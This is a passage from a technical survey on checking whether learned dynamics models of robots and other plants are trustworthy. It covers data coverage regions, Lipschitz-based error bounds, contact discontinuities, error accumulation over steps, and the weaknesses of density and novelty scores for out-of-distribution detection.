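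Splitting the reachable box makes the problem manageable in low dimensions. The verifier cuts the box in half, tests whether each piece fits in a single ball, and cuts again where it doesn't. If the centre of a piece lies outside every ball, the verifier has found an uncovered pair and can stop. Suppose the balls have radius 0.1 in the maximum norm and every point of the box is within 0.05 of a recording. Then every piece of side 0.1 fits in one ball, because its centre is within 0.05 of a recording and the rest of the piece is within 0.05 of that centre. A box of side 0.4 needs at most 4^d such pieces, which is 16 for d = 2, 4,096 for d = 6 and 16.8 million for d = 12.

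The smaller pieces also give tighter reachable sets. For the plant x + u under u = −0.5x, interval arithmetic on the states from −1 to 1 gave next states from −1.5 to 1.5. Splitting the states at zero gives the ranges −1 to 0.5 and −0.5 to 1, which together cover only −1 to 1.

With grid cells, the verifier looks up cubes in a table instead of searching for suitable balls. The engineer divides the space into cubes of side h, and D consists of the cubes that contain at least one recording. A box lies in D exactly when every cube it touches contains a recording. A box of side 0.4 usually touches three cubes of side 0.2 along each axis, so the verifier looks up 9 cubes for d = 2 and 531,441 for d = 12. The simplest way to check a zonotope is to put a box around it first, which causes some false alarms. Coverage depends on where the grid lines fall, because a recording covers every point of its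 cube, up to h away, but not a point just across the cube's wall.

### The covering radius and its cost

The *covering radius* of the recordings in D is the largest distance from any point of D to its nearest recording:

ρ = sup over z in D of min_i ‖z − z_i‖.

Knuth and colleagues call the covering radius ρ the dispersion and use it to bound the model's error. For a union of balls, ρ can't exceed the ball radius r, and for grid cells it can't exceed the cell width h in the maximum norm. A hull has no such limit. In the example with the hole, the hull's covering radius is 0.3 because the state 0 is 0.3 away from the nearest recordings.

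Covering a region of fixed size with a small radius takes many recordings. In the maximum norm, a ball of radius 0.1 is a cube of side 0.2, so five fit along each edge of the unit cube, and 5^d cover it. Fewer would not be enough, because each has volume 0.2^d and the unit cube has volume 1. This means 25 recordings for d = 2, 15,625 for d = 6 and about 244 million for d = 12. At 100 recordings per second, collecting the recordings for d = 12 takes 28 days, and the drone with d = 16 would need 48 years.

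Those totals also hold only if every recording is exactly at the centre of its cube. If recordings land at random, it takes about 160,000 of them on average to hit all 15,625 cubes for d = 6, and that guarantees only a radius of 0.2. In high dimensions, the radius shrinks slowly as data is added. In twelve dimensions, the covering radius over the unit cube is at least 0.158 with a million perfectly placed recordings and at least 0.089 with a billion.

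Chou and colleagues nevertheless used unions of balls to plan for a 4-dimensional car, a 6-dimensional quadrotor and a 22-dimensional task of moving a deformable object. This was possible because D only has to surround the recordings rather than fill a cube, and their planner chooses trajectories that stay near the recordings. A verifier has less freedom to choose trajectories because it has to follow the given controller from every starting state.

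### Regions from the Christoffel function

The method of Devonport and colleagues describes D with one polynomial inequality, however many recordings there are. It begins by choosing an order k and listing all products of the coordinates up to degree k in a vector v(z). For two coordinates and k = 2, v(z) is (1, z₁, z₂, z₁z₂, z₁², z₂²). The *moment matrix* M is the average of v(z_i)v(z_i)ᵀ over the recordings, and the empirical inverse Christoffel function is

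C(z) = v(z)ᵀ M⁻¹ v(z).

The function C(z) tends to be small where recordings are dense and large where they are sparse. The covered region D is the set of points z where C(z) ≤ α. We set α to the largest value of C at any recording, so D includes every recording.

In one dimension with k = 1, the formula reduces to C(x) = 1 + (x − m)²/s², where m is the mean of the recordings and s their standard deviation. The region is then an interval, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions, so it includes any hole. For recordings spread evenly from −1 to −0.3 and from 0.3 to 1, k = 2 gives

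C(x) = 1 + 2.16x² + 14.2(x² − 0.463)².

This is 7.25 at the outer ends, which sets α, and 4.05 at x = 0, so the region still includes the hole. Higher orders can exclude such holes. Devonport, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions*, tested order 10 on the Duffing oscillator, a two-dimensional chaotic system, and obtained a non-convex region that excluded an empty patch within the data.

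Their theorem covers any distribution, provided that the samples are independent. If the number of samples is at least

N = (5/ε)·[ln(4/δ) + B·ln(40/ε)],

where B is the number of products of the d coordinates up to degree 2k, then with probability at least 1 − δ the region contains at least 1 − ε of the distribution's probability. (Here ε is a probability, not a distance.) For d = 2, k = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹, this requires 156,626 samples. For d = 12, even k = 4 requires about 84 million. A different proof technique in the longer paper by Devonport and colleagues reduced the requirement for the oscillator from 70,307 to 11,000 samples at ε = 0.1. Consecutive recordings from one run are not independent, so an engineer who wants the guarantee may have to keep only one pair from each run.

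Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi (2023), in *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction*, restate the theorem as a conjecture. They object that the same samples determine both the polynomial and the threshold α. The objection seems mistaken, because the original proof uses a bound that holds for all polynomial regions of the given degree at once, including one chosen after seeing the data. Their alternative still needs far fewer samples. It computes the polynomial from one part of the data and α from N other samples. With confidence 1 − δ, the region then contains at least δ^(1/N) of the probability. With N = 2,000 and 99% confidence, it misses at most about 0.2%, whatever the dimension or order.

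Neither guarantee limits what the region wrongly includes. Tebjou and colleagues measured this on data filling four separate squares. With 10,000 samples, the region included 49.5% of the test points outside the squares at order 6, 11.7% at order 15 and 7.2% at order 18, although the guaranteed coverage was the same each time. (Isolation forests and one-class support vector machines, two learned outlier detectors, wrongly included 92.9% and 65.7%.)

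Setting α to the largest value at any sample also lets one faulty recording inflate the region. To prevent this, Tebjou and colleagues discard the p highest values, where p is an upper limit on the number of outliers. If at most 5% of 1,000 calibration samples are outliers, the region misses no more than 10% of the probability with 99.99% confidence, and no more than 6% with 84% confidence.

To test a reachable set, the verifier must show that C is at most α throughout it. For k = 1, C is convex, so its maximum over a box is at a corner. At higher orders, the verifier can bound C from above with interval arithmetic and split the box wherever the bound exceeds α. For the box from −0.2 to 0.2 and the order-2 polynomial above, x² lies between 0 and 0.04, so C is at most 4.14. This is below 7.25, so the verifier correctly reports that the box lies in D, even though the box contains no recordings.

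## Why a covered state can still be predicted wrongly

If a reachable set lies inside D, every state-control pair in it is near a recording. To conclude anything about the plant, the engineer also needs a number ε such that, at every pair in D, the model's predicted next state is within ε of the plant's actual next state. Knuth and colleagues calculate ε from three quantities, each of which can be wrong.

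### From distance to error

Let f be the plant and g the learned model. The *error function* f − g gives the difference between their next states at each pair z. Suppose every pair in D is within a distance b, the covering radius, of some recording. Suppose also that the error is at most e at every recording in D, and that the error function changes by at most L per unit of distance, where L is its *Lipschitz constant*.

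Now take any pair in D and its nearest recording. The error is at most e at the recording, and it can change by at most Lb between there and the pair. The error anywhere in D is therefore at most

ε = Lb + e.

Knuth and colleagues illustrate this with a plant that has one state variable and no control, which they approximate by a straight line between −1 and 2. With b = 0.3633, e = 0.1161 and L = 0.1919, ε is about 0.186. More than 60% of that is the training error e, so extra recordings could not bring ε below 0.116 unless the engineer also fitted a better model.

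L measures how fast the error changes, so it can be small even when the plant changes quickly. If the plant has slope 5 and the model has slope 4.9, L is only 0.1. An engineer who has only a separate bound on each slope can use the sum of the two, because the error can't change faster than that. In this example the sum is 9.9, which is 99 times larger than L. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) bounds the error with separate constants in this way.

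Chou and colleagues refine the bound by applying the argument to each recording separately and keeping the smallest result:

‖f(z) − g(z)‖ ≤ min_i (L‖z − z_i‖ + e_i),

where e_i is the error at recording i. Suppose L is 0.2. A recording 0.1 away with an error of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.12, while one 0.3 away with an error of 0.01 gives 0.07. The error is then at most 0.07. With this version, one badly fitted recording no longer raises the bound for the whole of D.

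### Planning with the bound

Knuth and colleagues used the bound to plan robot motions with learned models. They assume that the plant is deterministic and has at least as many controls as state variables, and that the model has the form g₀(x) + g₁(x)u. As described earlier, their D is the union of balls of radius r around recordings, here those that the model fits reasonably well.

The engineer can compute e directly, and b is at most r. L is harder to estimate because the engineer knows f only at sampled pairs. Knuth and colleagues draw a batch of pairs of sample points, divide the change in error between the two points in each pair by the distance between them, and keep the steepest slope. They repeat this for many batches. By a theorem in extreme-value statistics, such maxima follow one of three families of distributions as the batches become large. One family, the reverse Weibull, has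 a finite upper limit, and if the steepest slopes follow it, that limit is L. Knuth and colleagues fit this distribution, check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and add a margin so that the estimate is at least L with a chosen probability ρ.

Choosing r involves some circularity, because larger balls can contain steeper slopes and so increase ε. The planner also needs ε to be smaller than r, so that a ball of radius ε fits inside one of the balls that make up D. Since b is at most r, ε is at most Lr + e, which is less than r when

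L < 1 and r > e/(1 − L).

In the one-dimensional example, r must exceed about 0.144. The algorithm starts with a small r, estimates L, computes ε and enlarges r until r exceeds ε. It stops without a result if L reaches 1. If it succeeds, one recording within r − ε of a planned pair is enough to show that the whole ball of radius ε around that pair lies in D.

The controller then has to stop errors from accumulating. If there are as many controls as state variables, it can usually find a control that would take the model from the plant's actual state to the next planned state. Applying that control brings the plant back to within ε of the plan. Checking in advance that such a control exists requires Lipschitz constants for g₀ and g₁ as well. The guarantee therefore depends on three independent estimates and holds with probability ρ³, or about 0.927 for the ρ of 0.975 used in the experiments.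 It applies for all time, not just to a single run.

The table shows the largest distance between the planned state and the plant's actual state during a run, averaged over the runs, with the worst run in brackets. "Corrected" means the controller steers the plant back to the plan at each step. The baseline planner does not check coverage or whether a correcting control exists.

| Simulated system | ε | Checked, corrected | Checked, uncorrected | Baseline, corrected |
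|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional sine system | 0.215 | 0.099 (0.199) | 12.84 (20.92) | 8.75 (15.21) |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | 0.134 | 0.003 (0.008) | 0.020 (0.040) | 10.59 (153.26) |
| Robot arm, 7 joints | 0.111 | 0.010 (0.038) | 0.036 (0.142) | 0.090 (1.265) |

Every checked and corrected run stayed within ε. The paper's text gives the quadrotor's worst error as 0.011, still far below 0.134. In separate tests with obstacles, the quadrotor completed 500 plans and the arm completed 20, all without a collision, while example plans from the baseline collided in both settings. The arm's worst error in those tests was 0.107, just below its ε of 0.111.

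These are good results, but the baseline lacks two checks, so the comparison can't show how much coverage contributed. Dense data also explains less of the quadrotor's small ε than one might expect. The estimated L was 0.216, so an ε of 0.134 is compatible with a covering radius of up to 0.62, even though Knuth and colleagues used nine million recordings. L is so small partly because the time step is short. The model learns only how the state changes in a tenth of a second, and halving that time would roughly halve both the error and its slope but double the number of steps.

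### Metres, radians and distance

Knuth and colleagues apply the ordinary Euclidean norm to a quadrotor state that mixes metres and radians, so an ε of 0.134 could mean a difference of 13 centimetres in position or almost 8 degrees in tilt.

The bound is valid in any units that b and L share, but its size depends heavily on which units are chosen. Suppose the error changes by at most 0.01 per metre and by at most 1 per radian. A new pair is 0.5 metres and 0.01 radians from a recording where the error is zero. L is then about 1 and the distance about 0.5, so the bound is 0.5. If the engineer first multiplies all angles by 100, the distance rises to 1.12 but L drops to 0.014, so the bound falls to 0.016.

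A common default is to rescale every input to zero mean and unit variance, as Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) do before training in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*. This stretches any variable that hardly varied in the recordings, even if it has little effect on the error. Rescaling this way makes sense for training, but an engineer choosing D would do better to give more weight to the variables that affect the error most.

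### Low average error, high maximum

The bound requires e to be the largest error at any recording in D, but training usually minimises an average, and the largest error can be much greater than the average. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. The network's average error was 0.0028 and its largest was 0.19, almost 70 times as much.

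Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, warn that training on mean squared error may leave a heavy tail of large errors, so they minimise a chosen quantile of the error instead. Large errors may also be concentrated in particular states. *Dynamics-Aware Weighting for Deep Learning Forecasts of Chaotic Systems* (2026) notes that chaotic systems spend most of their time in quiet, recurring states, and that forecast errors are systematically large in the rare, complex ones. Giving those rare states more weight in training reduced long-run forecast error on a standard test equation. Recordings of a car that skids only occasionally seem likely to have a similar imbalance.

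Filtering the recordings doesn't remove the problem either. The filter of Knuth and colleagues discards badly fitted recordings, but a discarded recording may still lie inside the ball around one that the filter keeps. Their definition of e includes such recordings, so an engineer who computed e only from the kept recordings could get too low a value.

Even a correct e describes only the recordings, not the gaps between them. Berner and colleagues prove that if the engineer knows only that the target is a ReLU network of a given size with bounded weights, the number of samples needed to guarantee a small error everywhere grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This holds for any training algorithm, including one that chooses its own samples. With 15 inputs, seven layers, weights of at most 2 and a required accuracy of 1/1024, the number of samples exceeds the estimated number of atoms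 in the universe. If only the average squared error must be small, polynomially many samples are enough.

They also prove that a number of samples proportional to (1/ε)^d is enough for d inputs. The number needed to make Lb small grows in the same way, so the poor scaling isn't specific to covering D with balls. To need far fewer samples, the engineer has to know more about the plant, for instance that a low-degree polynomial describes it.

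### Estimating the steepest slope

L is the hardest of the three quantities to establish, because one narrow feature anywhere in D can determine it. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make a function's Lipschitz constant arbitrarily high even if the function is almost constant everywhere else. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, concludes that no estimate from a partial sample can be an upper bound on L. Samples can provide a lower bound that converges to L as they accumulate. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) uses such an estimate, the smallest constant consistent with the data, and proves that it converges asymptotically.

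Knuth and colleagues get an upper estimate of L only by assuming a shape for the distribution of the maxima. They acknowledge that the probability ρ is valid only as the batch size tends to infinity. Their goodness-of-fit test is weak protection because it often misses a mismatch when the sample is small. For the arm's tracking test, they estimated L from 275 samples in a 14-dimensional space.

Steep slopes are also harder to find in high dimensions, because random points are rarely close together. Two random points in a twelve-dimensional unit cube are typically about 1.4 apart, and even the closest of a million such pairs are about 0.3 apart. If the error jumped by 0.4 somewhere, a typical pair on opposite sides of the jump would give a slope of only about 0.3.

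*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) gives a worst-case bound on the probability of failing to estimate the Lipschitz constant L to within a tolerance δ. With n random samples in d dimensions, this probability is at most 3·exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)), where κ depends on d. For d = 12, halving δ takes about 8.4 million times as many samples to keep the same guarantee. *Learning Contraction Policies from Offline Data* (2021) assumes a known upper bound on L and still suggests the reverse Weibull method as a way to obtain one.

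If noise shifts each recorded next state by up to 0.01, two recordings with inputs only 0.001 apart can have next states that differ by 0.02 from noise alone, which is a slope of 20. More data produces closer pairs, so the estimated slope grows without limit and becomes useless. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects the slopes for noise of a known maximum size. It guarantees that, with enough data, few pairs will exceed the estimated slope, but a proof about all of D needs a slope that no pair exceeds.

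Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, no longer use L to bound the model's error. They train a second network, w(x, u), to predict the largest deviation between plant and model at each pair (x, u). They then use extreme-value statistics to estimate φ, the most by which the actual deviation can exceed w. With a chosen confidence, the deviation is at most w + φ throughout D. The method worked in tests on a small real quadrotor and a wheeled robot. It requires bounded noise, and φ is still extrapolated from samples to the whole of D.

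### Contact, friction and jumps

When a foot hits the ground or a stuck object starts to slide, the velocity can change almost instantly, and at a true jump no finite L exists.

For example, a plant's next state could be 0.5x when its current state x is below 0.55, and 0.5x + 0.4 otherwise. The engineer records it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and fits a ReLU network that joins the recordings with straight lines. Then b is 0.05 and e is zero. The error is zero at every recording, so an L estimated from these points is also zero, and so is ε, even though the model is wrong between 0.5 and 0.6.

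| x | Plant | Model | Model minus plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.52 | −0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

Fresh samples at 0.54 and 0.56 would reveal a slope of 16, but samples elsewhere would not. Denser recordings don't solve the problem. The plant's next state approaches 0.275 on one side of the jump and 0.675 on the other, so any continuous network must be wrong by at least 0.2 on one of the two sides. Recording every 0.001 instead of every 0.1 reduces the average error between 0 and 1 from 0.01 to 0.0002. But the largest error rises from 0.2 to 0.4, because one of the new recordings is exactly at the jump and the model's predictions rise to that value just before x = 0.55.

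Real contact dynamics are often very steep rather than discontinuous, but steep dynamics are still hard to learn. Parmar and colleagues simulated a mass falling onto springy ground and trained 100 networks for each of two stiffnesses. When the ground was 25 times stiffer, the mean squared error was about five times as high, and the networks disagreed about four times as much. They also simulated 10,000 throws of a die. With soft contact and plenty of data, the error on new throws fell to the level of the training error, but with stiff contact it stayed well above that level. Even in the stiffest setting, the ten-centimetre die sank 12 millimetres into the ground on average, so real contact is probably harder to learn.

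The underlying reason, given in *CHyLL* (2025), is that neural networks cannot uniformly approximate discontinuous functions. Tripathi and Raissi (2026), in *Hybrid-time PINNs*, show how wrong a smooth fit can be between samples. They fitted a network that takes time as its input to 50 noisy height measurements of a ball dropped from one metre. The network matched the samples to within the noise, but its predicted trajectory reached the ground once instead of four times and went more than three metres below it.

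One remedy is to build the jumps into the model. Tripathi and Raissi use a separate network for each interval between bounces, which recovers all four bounces and the bounciness of the ball almost exactly. *ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) learns the distance between bodies, which varies smoothly, and computes the impacts from it. It needed only 60 seconds of real data to predict realistic impacts. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (2026) keeps a smoothed model but derives an explicit bound on its difference from the non-smooth contact dynamics. All three rely on some knowledge of the mechanics. Tripathi and Raissi, for example, assume that the engineer knows the equations of motion and the bounce rule apart from a few parameters.

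### When the same pair has several futures

The bound also assumes that each state-control pair has one next state. If the recorded state leaves out something that affects the next state, the same pair may have several. Suppose the same x and u take a robot to 0.5 with a full battery and to 0.3 with a low one. Any single prediction is then wrong by at least 0.1 in one of the two cases.

*Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion* (2026) describes the general case, in which unobserved variables can make the next state effectively random. A model that makes a single prediction then has an error at each step that training cannot remove. In the battery example, if the recordings include both battery levels at the same pair, e is at least 0.1, so the engineer has a useful warning. If they include only full batteries, e can be zero even though the model is wrong by 0.2 whenever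 the battery is low.

A plant that changes after recording causes the same problem. Tripathi and Raissi mention press-fitted parts, whose friction changes with wear and corrosion. If the engineer knows that wear will shift the next state by at most Δ anywhere in D, then ε + Δ is a valid bound, but the old recordings contain no evidence about Δ.

Hashemi and colleagues extend the conformal margins described earlier to handle such changes. Their margin stays valid for any new distribution of errors within a chosen distance τ of the original one. The distance can be total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. To cover 95% of cases with τ = 0.03, the margin then has to include about 98% of the calibration errors. With τ = 0.05 or more, no finite margin is enough. The engineer has to choose τ, which again requires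 knowing how the plant might change.

### Small errors over many steps

Even a correct ε limits the error over one step only. The first prediction is slightly wrong, and the next one starts from that wrong state. Suppose the closed-loop model multiplies the distance between nearby states by at most K per step. While plant and model both stay in D, the distance d(t) between them then satisfies

d(t+1) ≤ K·d(t) + ε.

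With K = 1.2 and ε = 0.01, this allows an error of 0.074 after five steps and 1.87 after twenty. With K = 0.5, the error never exceeds 0.02. In the sine system of Knuth and colleagues, the plans stayed inside D, but without correction the plant drifted to the edge of D, left it and diverged.

Small one-step errors can also change whether a trajectory converges or diverges. Suppose the plant multiplies the state by 0.999 at each step and the model multiplies it by 1.001. For states between −1 and 1, their next states differ by at most 0.002. Starting from 0.5, the plant's state decays toward zero and is 0.18 after a thousand steps, while the model's state grows without limit and has reached 1.36 by then.

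In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained networks on 10,000 points from one trajectory of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations from atmospheric science with chaotic solutions. The model they highlight had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points, but when they ran it for a long time, it followed a path unlike almost every true trajectory.

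They then trained networks with an extra penalty on errors in the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives describing how a small change in the current state affects the next state. The table compares the two kinds of training for three network designs. *Lyapunov exponents* are the average rates at which small differences between trajectories grow or shrink.

| Network | Training | Error in long-run distribution | Error in Lyapunov exponents | Error in long-run mean |
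|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Values only | 18.97 | 9.70 | 15.22 |
| Fully connected | Values and Jacobian | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Residual | Values only | 1.36 | 10.85 | 0.78 |
| Residual | Values and Jacobian | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Fourier | Values only | 10.54 | 22.16 | 9.43 |
| Fourier | Values and Jacobian | 1.31 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

For smooth functions on a convex region, L is the largest difference, in matrix norm, between the plant's Jacobian and the model's. A model trained only on values can have a tiny error at every recording and still have a large L.

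Park and colleagues explain the improvement through *shadowing*. In an idealised class of chaotic systems, if a model's values and Jacobians are both accurate enough, some true trajectory stays close to each model trajectory. That true trajectory may be atypical, however, and then the model's long-run statistics are wrong even though its Jacobians are accurate. They found this in a one-dimensional example. In principle, a verifier could use shadowing to account for all the model's errors by slightly enlarging the initial set and every reachable set. But few real plants are likely to belong to the idealised class.

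Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh (2026) point out in *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* that matching Jacobians at the training states doesn't control how they vary in between, and that models trained this way can still drift into false long-run behaviour. Their method therefore compares Jacobians at randomly shifted states, which also penalises errors in the second derivatives. In 5,000 long runs on the Lorenz system, from five separately trained models, it produced no catastrophic errors in the Lyapunov exponents, whereas penalising second derivatives directly produced such errors in four out of five models.

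These methods need the true system's Jacobians, which a simulator can supply but a robot's recordings do not contain. Kang, Nguyen and Bui-Thanh's method also needs a simulator that can be started from any shifted state. *Watch your neighbors* (Ko, 2026) instead compares where the model and the true system send small patches of neighbouring states. This improved Jacobian accuracy considerably. An engineer might be able to make the same comparison from recordings alone if enough recorded states fell in each patch.

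How much long-run accuracy matters depends on how the model is used. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) considers scientific models that run on their own, where short-term accuracy is not enough. *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (2026) describes training directly on the long-run distribution of states, because trajectories in a chaotic system can separate quickly even when the learned dynamics are qualitatively right.

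Matching a system's long-run statistics is the wrong target for a reach-avoid proof. A model could correctly predict how often a drone comes near a wall but be wrong about which starting states lead there. Park and colleagues trained one model that reproduced the Lorenz system's distribution of states well but approximated its equations poorly. A proof covering ten steps can tolerate wrong long-run statistics if the verifier widens the reachable set by a valid error bound ε at every step.

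## What density and novelty scores measure and where they fail

As the number of variables grows, explicit regions such as hulls and unions of balls require too much computation or exclude too much, so many engineers use a score instead. A *novelty detector* computes a number s(z) that should be low for pairs like the recordings and high for others, and it rejects z if s(z) exceeds a threshold τ. The covered region is then D = {z : s(z) ≤ τ}. The Christoffel function is one such score, and the negative of an estimated density is another. Most research on these scores concerns images, where a detector is useful if it sorts a stream of inputs with few mistakes on average, but a low average error rate is not enough to prove a claim about every trajectory.

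### What each score responds to

A *kernel density estimate* places a small bump on every recording and averages the bumps:

p(z) = (1/N)·[K(z − z₁) + … + K(z − z_N)],

where K is usually a Gaussian of width h. The width matters as much as the radius does for a union of balls. In the example with a hole between −0.3 and 0.3, the estimated density at 0 is 0.5% of its value at the outer ends if h = 0.1, and 65% if h = 0.3.

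Density depends on the share of time the plant spent in each region, not on the amount of data. If the engineer keeps recording while a robot stands still until the number of recordings doubles, the estimated density of every pair recorded during movement halves, even though all the movement data is still there. Ten times as much data in the same proportions leaves the density unchanged but shrinks the covering radius.

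A *normalizing flow* is a neural network f that maps inputs invertibly to a simple distribution p₀, usually a Gaussian. Its density is

log p(z) = log p₀(f(z)) + log |det J(z)|,

where J is the Jacobian of f. The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around z. Training raises the average of log p(z) over the recordings.

Distance to the nearest recording, or to the k-th nearest, shows whether data exist nearby, as the error bound Lb + e requires. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far z is from the mean, relative to the spread of the data in that direction. Unlike checking each variable separately, it detects unusual combinations of ordinary values, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. It doesn't detect holes in the data, because the order-1 Christoffel function is one plus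 its square. Image detectors usually compute both distances on features inside a trained network (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026, *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*), so two very different inputs can be close together if the network gives them similar features.

*Reconstruction error* is the difference between an input and a network's attempt to restore it after compressing it to a few numbers. Recordings made under u = −0.5x lie on a line, so a linear network can compress each one to a single number and restore it perfectly. Its error is 0.27 at (1, −0.8), a pair that the controller u = −0.8x produces. But the error measures only distance from the line, so it is zero at (3, −1.5), even though that pair is 2.24 away from the nearest recording if the recorded states end at 1.

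*One-class classifiers* learn a boundary from familiar data alone. A one-class support vector machine encloses most of the samples, while DeepSVDD trains a network to map all the samples close to one point and scores a new input by how far from that point it lands. Cheng and colleagues also describe monitors that store which units of a network are on or off for each training input and reject any input whose pattern isn't stored. Such a monitor always accepts the training data, but it can also accept inputs far from them. The earlier model of x(t+1) = 1.2x has two ReLU units whose on/off pattern is the same for every positive x, so if the training data include x = 0.5, the monitor also accepts x = 1,000.

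Ensemble disagreement measures how much trained models differ, and Young's experiment showed that these differences can vanish away from the data. Disagreement can also combine the effects of missing knowledge and noise in the plant. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a robot safety method that therefore subtracts the noise that the individual models predict.

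### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar inputs

A model trained to give its data high density can give even higher density to unfamiliar data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. An image has 3,072 values, so the gap amounts to about 3,300 bits, or a density about 2^3300 times higher for the house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, behaved the same way. A flow trained on house numbers, however, did not give higher density to CIFAR-10.

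Later work offers several explanations, with different implications for coverage. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, point out that the densest region may contain very little probability. In a twelve-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density at the centre is about 400 times that at a typical sample, yet only about 14 in a million samples fall within distance 1 of the centre. They therefore accept inputs whose log-density is close to the average, which caught several of the difficult cases. For a learned plant model, however, this test can reject inputs that the training data cover relatively well. With a million recordings drawn from this Gaussian, the test would reject the centre even though the nearest recording is about 0.8 away, compared with about 1.3 for a typical new sample.

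Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, describe a more harmful case, using a mixture of two distant Gaussians in three dimensions. The first holds nearly all the probability and has width σ in two directions and a tiny width ε in the third. The second has a small weight δ, with width σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The density at the second centre is higher whenever ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, it is ten times higher. A fitted model can therefore have a thin spike of high density where there were no recordings, and the spike can hold so little probability that samples from the model would hardly ever land in it. Kamkari and colleagues add a second test, which rejects an input if the model's density around it extends in unusually few directions. Using both tests matched or surpassed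 the best results from the same kinds of model.

A third explanation, from *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Let P be the familiar distribution, Q the unfamiliar one and p the model. The average log-density on P minus that on Q equals

KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P),

where H is entropy and KL measures how badly p fits a distribution. If Q is much less spread out than P, the total can be negative even for a model that fits P perfectly. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use this to repair the ordering. They add noise to each input before scoring it, with more noise for inputs that look less like a stored bank of training images. The repair worked about as well when they discarded the input and gave the flow only the noise. The useful information must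 then have come from the comparison with stored images, which is itself a kind of nearest-neighbour score.

*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) is relevant to whether these failures matter for a plant with a dozen variables. It tests 47 tabular data sets, most with fewer than 100 variables, and measures AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random familiar sample as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one.

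| Detector | Mean AUROC, 47 data sets |
|---|---|
| Flow likelihood | 0.858 |
| Local outlier factor (compares local densities) | 0.817 |
| Isolation forest | 0.801 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.769 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.656 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the flow's better behaviour to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between variables. This is encouraging for plant models, although variables recorded under a fixed controller can be strongly correlated. They also count a flow as failing only if most other detectors do clearly better, so its AUROC below 0.5 on one data set did not count as a failure because most of the others were below 0.5 too. With an average AUROC of 0.858, the flow still misranks about one in seven pairs of normal and anomalous samples. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats the problem as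 open for images.

### Density depends on the coordinates

A perfect density would not settle the matter either. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], so its density is 1 everywhere and gives no reason to prefer any value. Now describe the same quantity by y = x², as an engineer might by logging kinetic energy in place of speed. Since y is below a given value t exactly when x is below √t, the probability of this is √t, and differentiating gives the density

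p(y) = 1/(2√y).

This density is 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.56 at x = 0.9. A density level set that keeps 95% of the probability now excludes every x above 0.95. With the coordinate (1 − x)², it would exclude every x below 0.05 instead. The recordings and the plant are the same in all three cases.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that changing coordinates can make density match almost any score. If the density is positive on a convex region, then for any continuous score bounded below by a positive number, some invertible change of coordinates makes the new density at each point equal to that point's score. Typicality has the same weakness, because some coordinates make the data uniform, and every point is then typical.

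Changing units doesn't change a density ranking, because going from metres to centimetres divides every density by the same factor. Distances do depend on units, but the engineer can scale each variable by its effect on the model's error, as described earlier, and there is no similar rule for relating density to error.

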